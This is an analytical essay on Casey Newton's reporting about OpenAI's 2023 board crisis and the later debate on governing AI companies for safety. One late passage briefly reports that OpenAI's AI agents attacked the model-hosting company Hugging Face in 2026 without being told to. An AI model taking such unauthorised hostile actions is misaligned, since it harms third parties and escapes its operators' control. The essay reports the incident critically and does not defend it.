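Newton did better on the settlement. He reported that Altman's team at first wanted Altman reinstated and every director gone, as the employees' letter also demanded. By holding out for a few days, the directors won three concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, the departing directors got a say in choosing new members, and the new board would commission an independent investigation of the firing. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would appoint up to six more directors. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board.

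The text messages support Newton's account of the bargaining. On Tuesday morning Altman was still talking about a board of five. Nadella asked whether the plan was Summers, one other person and "you three", which seems to include Altman. Later that day Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, leaving himself out. "It's bullshit but i want to save this", he wrote. Toner has also said the outcome was neither of the two options presented to the staff. Since Newton's information probably came from the directors' side, her agreement is weaker evidence than Altman's own messages.

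Newton also reported that the old board had talked to Taylor about one of its vacant seats before the firing. If this is right, it helps explain how the two sides settled on him so quickly after Altman put him forward on the Tuesday. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him in 2025, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers.

Newton wrote that Altman got "a worse deal on Tuesday" than on the Friday he was fired. The comparison is confusing, because Altman had no deal that Friday. Newton apparently meant that Altman settled for less than his team had first asked for, which is true.

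It is harder to say whether Altman ended up worse off than before the firing. He had lost his board seat and faced an investigation by lawyers, and Brockman had lost the chairmanship. But three of the four directors who fired him were gone, and any future board would know that nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave with him. Microsoft also gained an observer's seat on the board, which it had pushed for after the firing and kept until July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

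Altman's losses did not last. He rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months after his return, after WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require his removal. By June, Newton called the new directors "more business-minded" and noted that they had stood by Altman. The departing directors' most lasting gain was D'Angelo's place on the board. He was still a director at the time of the trial in May 2026, but Brockman was not.

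## What did Newton conclude about governing AI companies for safety?

In November 2023 Newton defended the reasons for putting a nonprofit board in charge of OpenAI but condemned how the board used its power. He expected the failure to discourage other AI companies from trying anything similar. He doesn't seem to have argued the question at such length again. In later columns he looked for other checks on the companies, first employees who speak out and, by 2026, the labs' own warnings.

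### The argument of 20 November

Most of the attention, Newton wrote in Platformer, had gone to the value the board had destroyed. He thought most people would never care what OpenAI was worth. They would care which jobs its technology destroyed or created, and which features it disabled before release. Somebody has to make those choices, and at OpenAI it was the board. Before readers blamed the nonprofit for the fiasco, he wanted them to consider why the founders had chosen one:

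1. The founders chose a nonprofit so that profit would not steer AGI.
2. The cost of training models then forced a for-profit arm on them.
3. The board's job stayed the same. It had to put safe development ahead of money.
4. The directors' worries were reasonable. Effective altruists had funded research on the long-term consequences of AI well before large language models were widely available, and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggested they were right about the speed of progress. OpenAI "was never meant to compete on speed", yet it had rushed out ChatGPT for fear that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot.
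5. The board still "overplayed its hand". History might judge that it had served the mission well, but it also had a duty to look after OpenAI as an institution, and "in that, it failed entirely".

Newton thought the directors were "right to worry about the terms on which we build the future", but that they had made AI safety advocates look like laughingstocks. He suspected it would be a long time before anyone else in the industry tried anything but "the path of least resistance".

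Newton argues that the same safety questions come across differently in different organizations, such as whether a model could help someone design a bioweapon, or could run a scheme for cybercriminals. He writes that these questions are "extremely annoying" at a for-profit company, because they add layers of review to a product, but at a nonprofit they "can feel like the only questions to ask".

Newton was probably right that donations would not have been enough for OpenAI, though Musk's lawyers later disputed that it had needed investors at all. At the 2026 trial, according to *Live updates* from the Bay Area television station KTVU, one of the lawyers pointed out to Altman that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year. At that rate, a charity could have matched Microsoft's $13 billion in under five years. But Stanford has generations of alumni to ask, and Musk, OpenAI's best-known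 early donor, gave about $38 million, well short of the $100 million he had claimed.

The link between the directors' worries about safety and the firing is weaker. Newton wrote that they "would not be the first people to break with Altman" over OpenAI's mission, and he spent much of the column defending fears about dangerous AI. But WilmerHale found that the board did not fire Altman over safety or the pace of development, and Toner's testimony is about honesty and oversight. The crisis was therefore a poor test of whether a nonprofit board can put safety before profit. It tested the more basic question of whether directors can remove a chief executive they no longer believe.

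### Could the board have won?

Newton gave two explanations for the board's defeat, and they have opposite implications for nonprofit control. One was that the board could never have won, which would mean that its right to fire Altman gave it very little power, whoever the directors were. The other was that the board lost because it stayed silent, in which case the same arrangement might work with more capable directors. Newton's sympathy for the nonprofit makes most sense if better directors could have won, which conflicts with his claim that they could not.

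Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, thought in March 2024 that Altman had taken a real risk. Chief executives rarely fight back as he did. He could have left quietly and started a rival company or a chip business, with plenty of investors and a founder's stake. Instead he bet that the board would botch the fight and give in rather than let OpenAI collapse.

Mowshowitz still blamed the directors for not seeing it coming. Altman had a reputation for relishing such fights and had no equity to lose. OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft. The board had neither the employees' trust nor a secure replacement, and it was unwilling to justify itself. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilize the company. This seems to conflict with what Newton heard from his sources, who said the board correctly anticipated the resources Altman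 would muster. Perhaps the directors planned for a fight before the vote but not after it.

A better-prepared board might have won, but explaining Altman's firing would not have been enough. The board also needed a successor who supported the decision and some understanding with Microsoft, and OpenAI's bylaws provided neither.

Newton also imagined a different Altman, "content to do one job and do it well", who could have managed the board's concerns while still building a giant company. This assumes that the board objected mainly to his outside ventures, which Toner's examples do not support. Even without a chip company or an eyeball scanner, Altman could have kept the ChatGPT launch from the board or misinformed it about safety procedures. If the directors' account is right, he needed to be more candid with them to keep their support, however many companies he ran. Altman testified in 2026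 that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the directors and had not tried to deceive them.

### Thompson, Lee and Roose

Ben Thompson, who analyzes the technology business, agreed with Newton about the board's job. In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written while Altman was still expected to join Microsoft, he noted that the directors had no duty to make money and were entitled to fire a chief executive they thought was failing the mission. But he drew the opposite lesson from Newton, because he thought the crisis had shown that every company ought to be a for-profit corporation.

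Thompson's first reason was that a partner such as Microsoft could not safely build its products on a company whose directors were free to ignore that partner's interests. His second was that the directors had no leverage, because OpenAI had given Microsoft rights to its technology in exchange for computing power. OpenAI, which was committed to safe AI, was about to hand its work, and probably many of its people, to one of the largest for-profit companies in the world. Thompson also distrusted executives without a financial stake, because answering to shareholders "holds the more messianic impulses in check".

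The point about leverage is stronger than anything in Newton's column, and Microsoft's job offer supports it. But it shows that a nonprofit should not depend on one company for its computers, which is far from showing that nonprofits cannot own businesses. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified at the 2026 trial that for-profit affiliates are "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits. His examples were Hershey and Mozilla, which Newton had also cited. Neither has ever needed money on OpenAI's scale. Thompson also did not answer Newton's main question, which is who inside a company will insist on caution if it costs the company money.

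Timothy B. Lee, who was more interested in the researchers, argued in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* that OpenAI could not go back to being an elite research group, because without aggressive commercialization it could not pay for hundreds of top scientists or billions of dollars' worth of training. If the scientists left, he argued, power over AI would shift to companies like Microsoft and Google, which might care even less about safety. This is a serious problem for Newton's view, because a board that wins its fight but loses its researchers controls very little. Lee also predicted that Altman would emerge from the crisis stronger, wherever he ended up working.

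Lee assumed that the four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI, which later testimony does not support. His account of their backgrounds is more useful. Toner's seat had belonged to Holden Karnofsky, an executive at Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist foundation that gave at least $30 million to OpenAI in its early years. Karnofsky, who was married to one of Anthropic's founders, gave up the seat to avoid a conflict of interest. Toner had worked at the same foundation, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity it funded. Lee saw nothing improper in this. Still, two of the three independent directors came from one small philanthropic network, which can't have helped their standing with a staff that hardly thought about the nonprofit.

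On the Hard Fork episode of 22 November, Roose said that the capitalists had won. Newton replied that the people worried about safety had lost power but would not disappear.

### The new board

On 27 November, Newton wrote in Platformer that the old directors, for all their failures, appeared to have succeeded in "putting a new governance structure into place". Mowshowitz judged that structure by its members. He thought a board exists mainly to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its own successors, so he considered prestige and connections irrelevant.

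In March 2024 OpenAI added three people to its board: Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Mowshowitz granted that they had the gravitas the old board lacked. As far as he could tell, though, none of them understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on whether it might cause human extinction. With Sutskever, Toner and Brockman gone, he doubted that anyone on the board could check Altman's technical claims. He wanted at least one more technical expert and one strong advocate for taking the risk of extinction seriously.

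OpenAI added an AI safety expert to its board that August, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. According to KTVU, Kolter told the court in 2026 that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. As a sitting director he could hardly have said otherwise without condemning himself, but he could at least follow a technical argument. Simo, who had joined the board to oversee Altman, was working for him by December 2025, in charge of OpenAI's apps.

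### Newton's later view

By June 2024 Newton had stopped looking to boards to keep AI companies safe. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Newton wrote in Platformer that he recognized the pattern from Meta, Google and Twitter, where a company hires idealists to build safeguards and listens to them for a while. Then commercial incentives take over, the company cuts the team's funding, and some of the idealists go public.

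Newton was sympathetic to the safety argument but had begun to find it "a bit tedious", because the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying and the signers had little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. His recommendations were much more modest than a board with the power to stop the company. He concluded that companies ought to prioritize research on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems act as people intend, and that employees should be free to discuss the risks they see.

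A year later, Newton was gloomier about Altman. At a live Hard Fork show in June 2025, Altman and Lightcap walked on stage before their introduction and challenged the hosts about the Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton recalled that Altman once had a board with varied views on safety and "had to play by other people's rules". Now, he wrote, Altman seemed to follow only his own. A stage entrance is thin evidence for that claim, and Altman was then trying to get a corporate restructuring past two state attorneys general, who did not let him have it on his own terms.

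That column opens with a note that Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic. His two November 2023 pieces and his June 2024 column have no such note. He was telling podcast listeners about the relationship by April 2025, so he apparently began disclosing it between those last two dates. By the end of August 2026, he was writing "fiancé" in the note. Anthropic competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety, so Newton has a personal interest in the subject on which he had grown more critical of OpenAI. He is open about this, and much of his criticism rests on things OpenAI has publicly done.

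Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), published in December for the company's tenth birthday, is full of examples of that. Newton cited a video app designed to hold attention like TikTok, plans for erotic chat, and months of work to win back engagement after OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering to protect users' mental health. Growth and engagement were increasingly "winning arguments" inside the company, which on most days seemed more worried about losing users than about catastrophe. The article is Newton's best reply to Thompson, though he did not present it as one, because it shows that commercial discipline had arrived and was working against caution.

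In February 2026, Newton's Platformer article *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had broken up a seven-person group it created in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting humanity. The group's leader became "chief futurist" and the other members moved to different teams, similar to the pattern Newton had described two years earlier.

In summer 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI investigated, published its findings and let outside researchers see more. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) pointed out that light American regulation did not require OpenAI to release that much detail. He suggested that people should perhaps listen to the industry's calls for a slowdown. Ten days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) acknowledged that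 AI companies are flawed messengers, since critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing or of seeking rules that suit them. But a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had drawn 159 million views, and the risk of human extinction had moved from the fringe to the center of conversation.

Newton's answer to Roose has therefore held up. The safety faction survived and now has a far larger audience than in 2023, though it has not obviously regained power inside OpenAI. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They told NPR that the stated reasons were pretexts, and that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, which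 it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Two fired OpenAI safety researchers then told their side on Machine Gods, the podcast that Newton and Roose launched that month in partnership with NPR. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) mentioned the firings only in passing, but promised to take such warnings seriously because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". Whoever is right, the firings expose a weakness in what Newton asked for in 2024. Employees may be free to talk about risk in general, but the company still decides which information is sensitive and who gets fired over it.

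### How the forecast turned out

After the firing, investors reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and in December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that made grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, rejected the plan.

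They accepted a revised version in October 2025. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and would no longer limit investors' returns. Microsoft agreed in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. The nonprofit kept some control and 26 percent of the company.

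In return, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the most important one requires directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security. The group called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Whitmer called the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss". Mowshowitz was angrier. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, on thezvi, he estimated that the deal moved hundreds of billions of dollars away from the nonprofit.

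Newton correctly forecast what OpenAI would want, but he did not foresee who would obstruct it. In his 2023 argument, he mentioned government only as an option the founders had rejected, yet two state officials preserved more of the nonprofit's authority than its own board had. The safety clause resembles the duty he attributed to the old directors but covers a narrower set of decisions. Nobody will know how effective it is until directors use it against the company's commercial interests. Platformer does not appear to have devoted a column to the restructuring, and Newton gave it one sentence in his birthday column.

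Platformer also seems not to have published a column on the 2026 trial, in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims failed on the deadline, the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose, but it did remove an obstacle for the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and reported that it remained on track for one of the largest public offerings in history. In November 2023, when Altman was apparently gone, Newton had found it "extremely difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could raise the money it needed.

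Newton's forecast was about the rest of the industry, where Anthropic is the obvious company to check. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock. Anthropic set up the trust before the OpenAI crisis, so it isn't an example of a company trying something new afterwards, but Anthropic kept it when it filed to go public in October 2026. Fortune reported that, under the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. People without shares can therefore choose most of the directors, as they could at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees have never had to decide whether they would accept such a board firing their chief executive.
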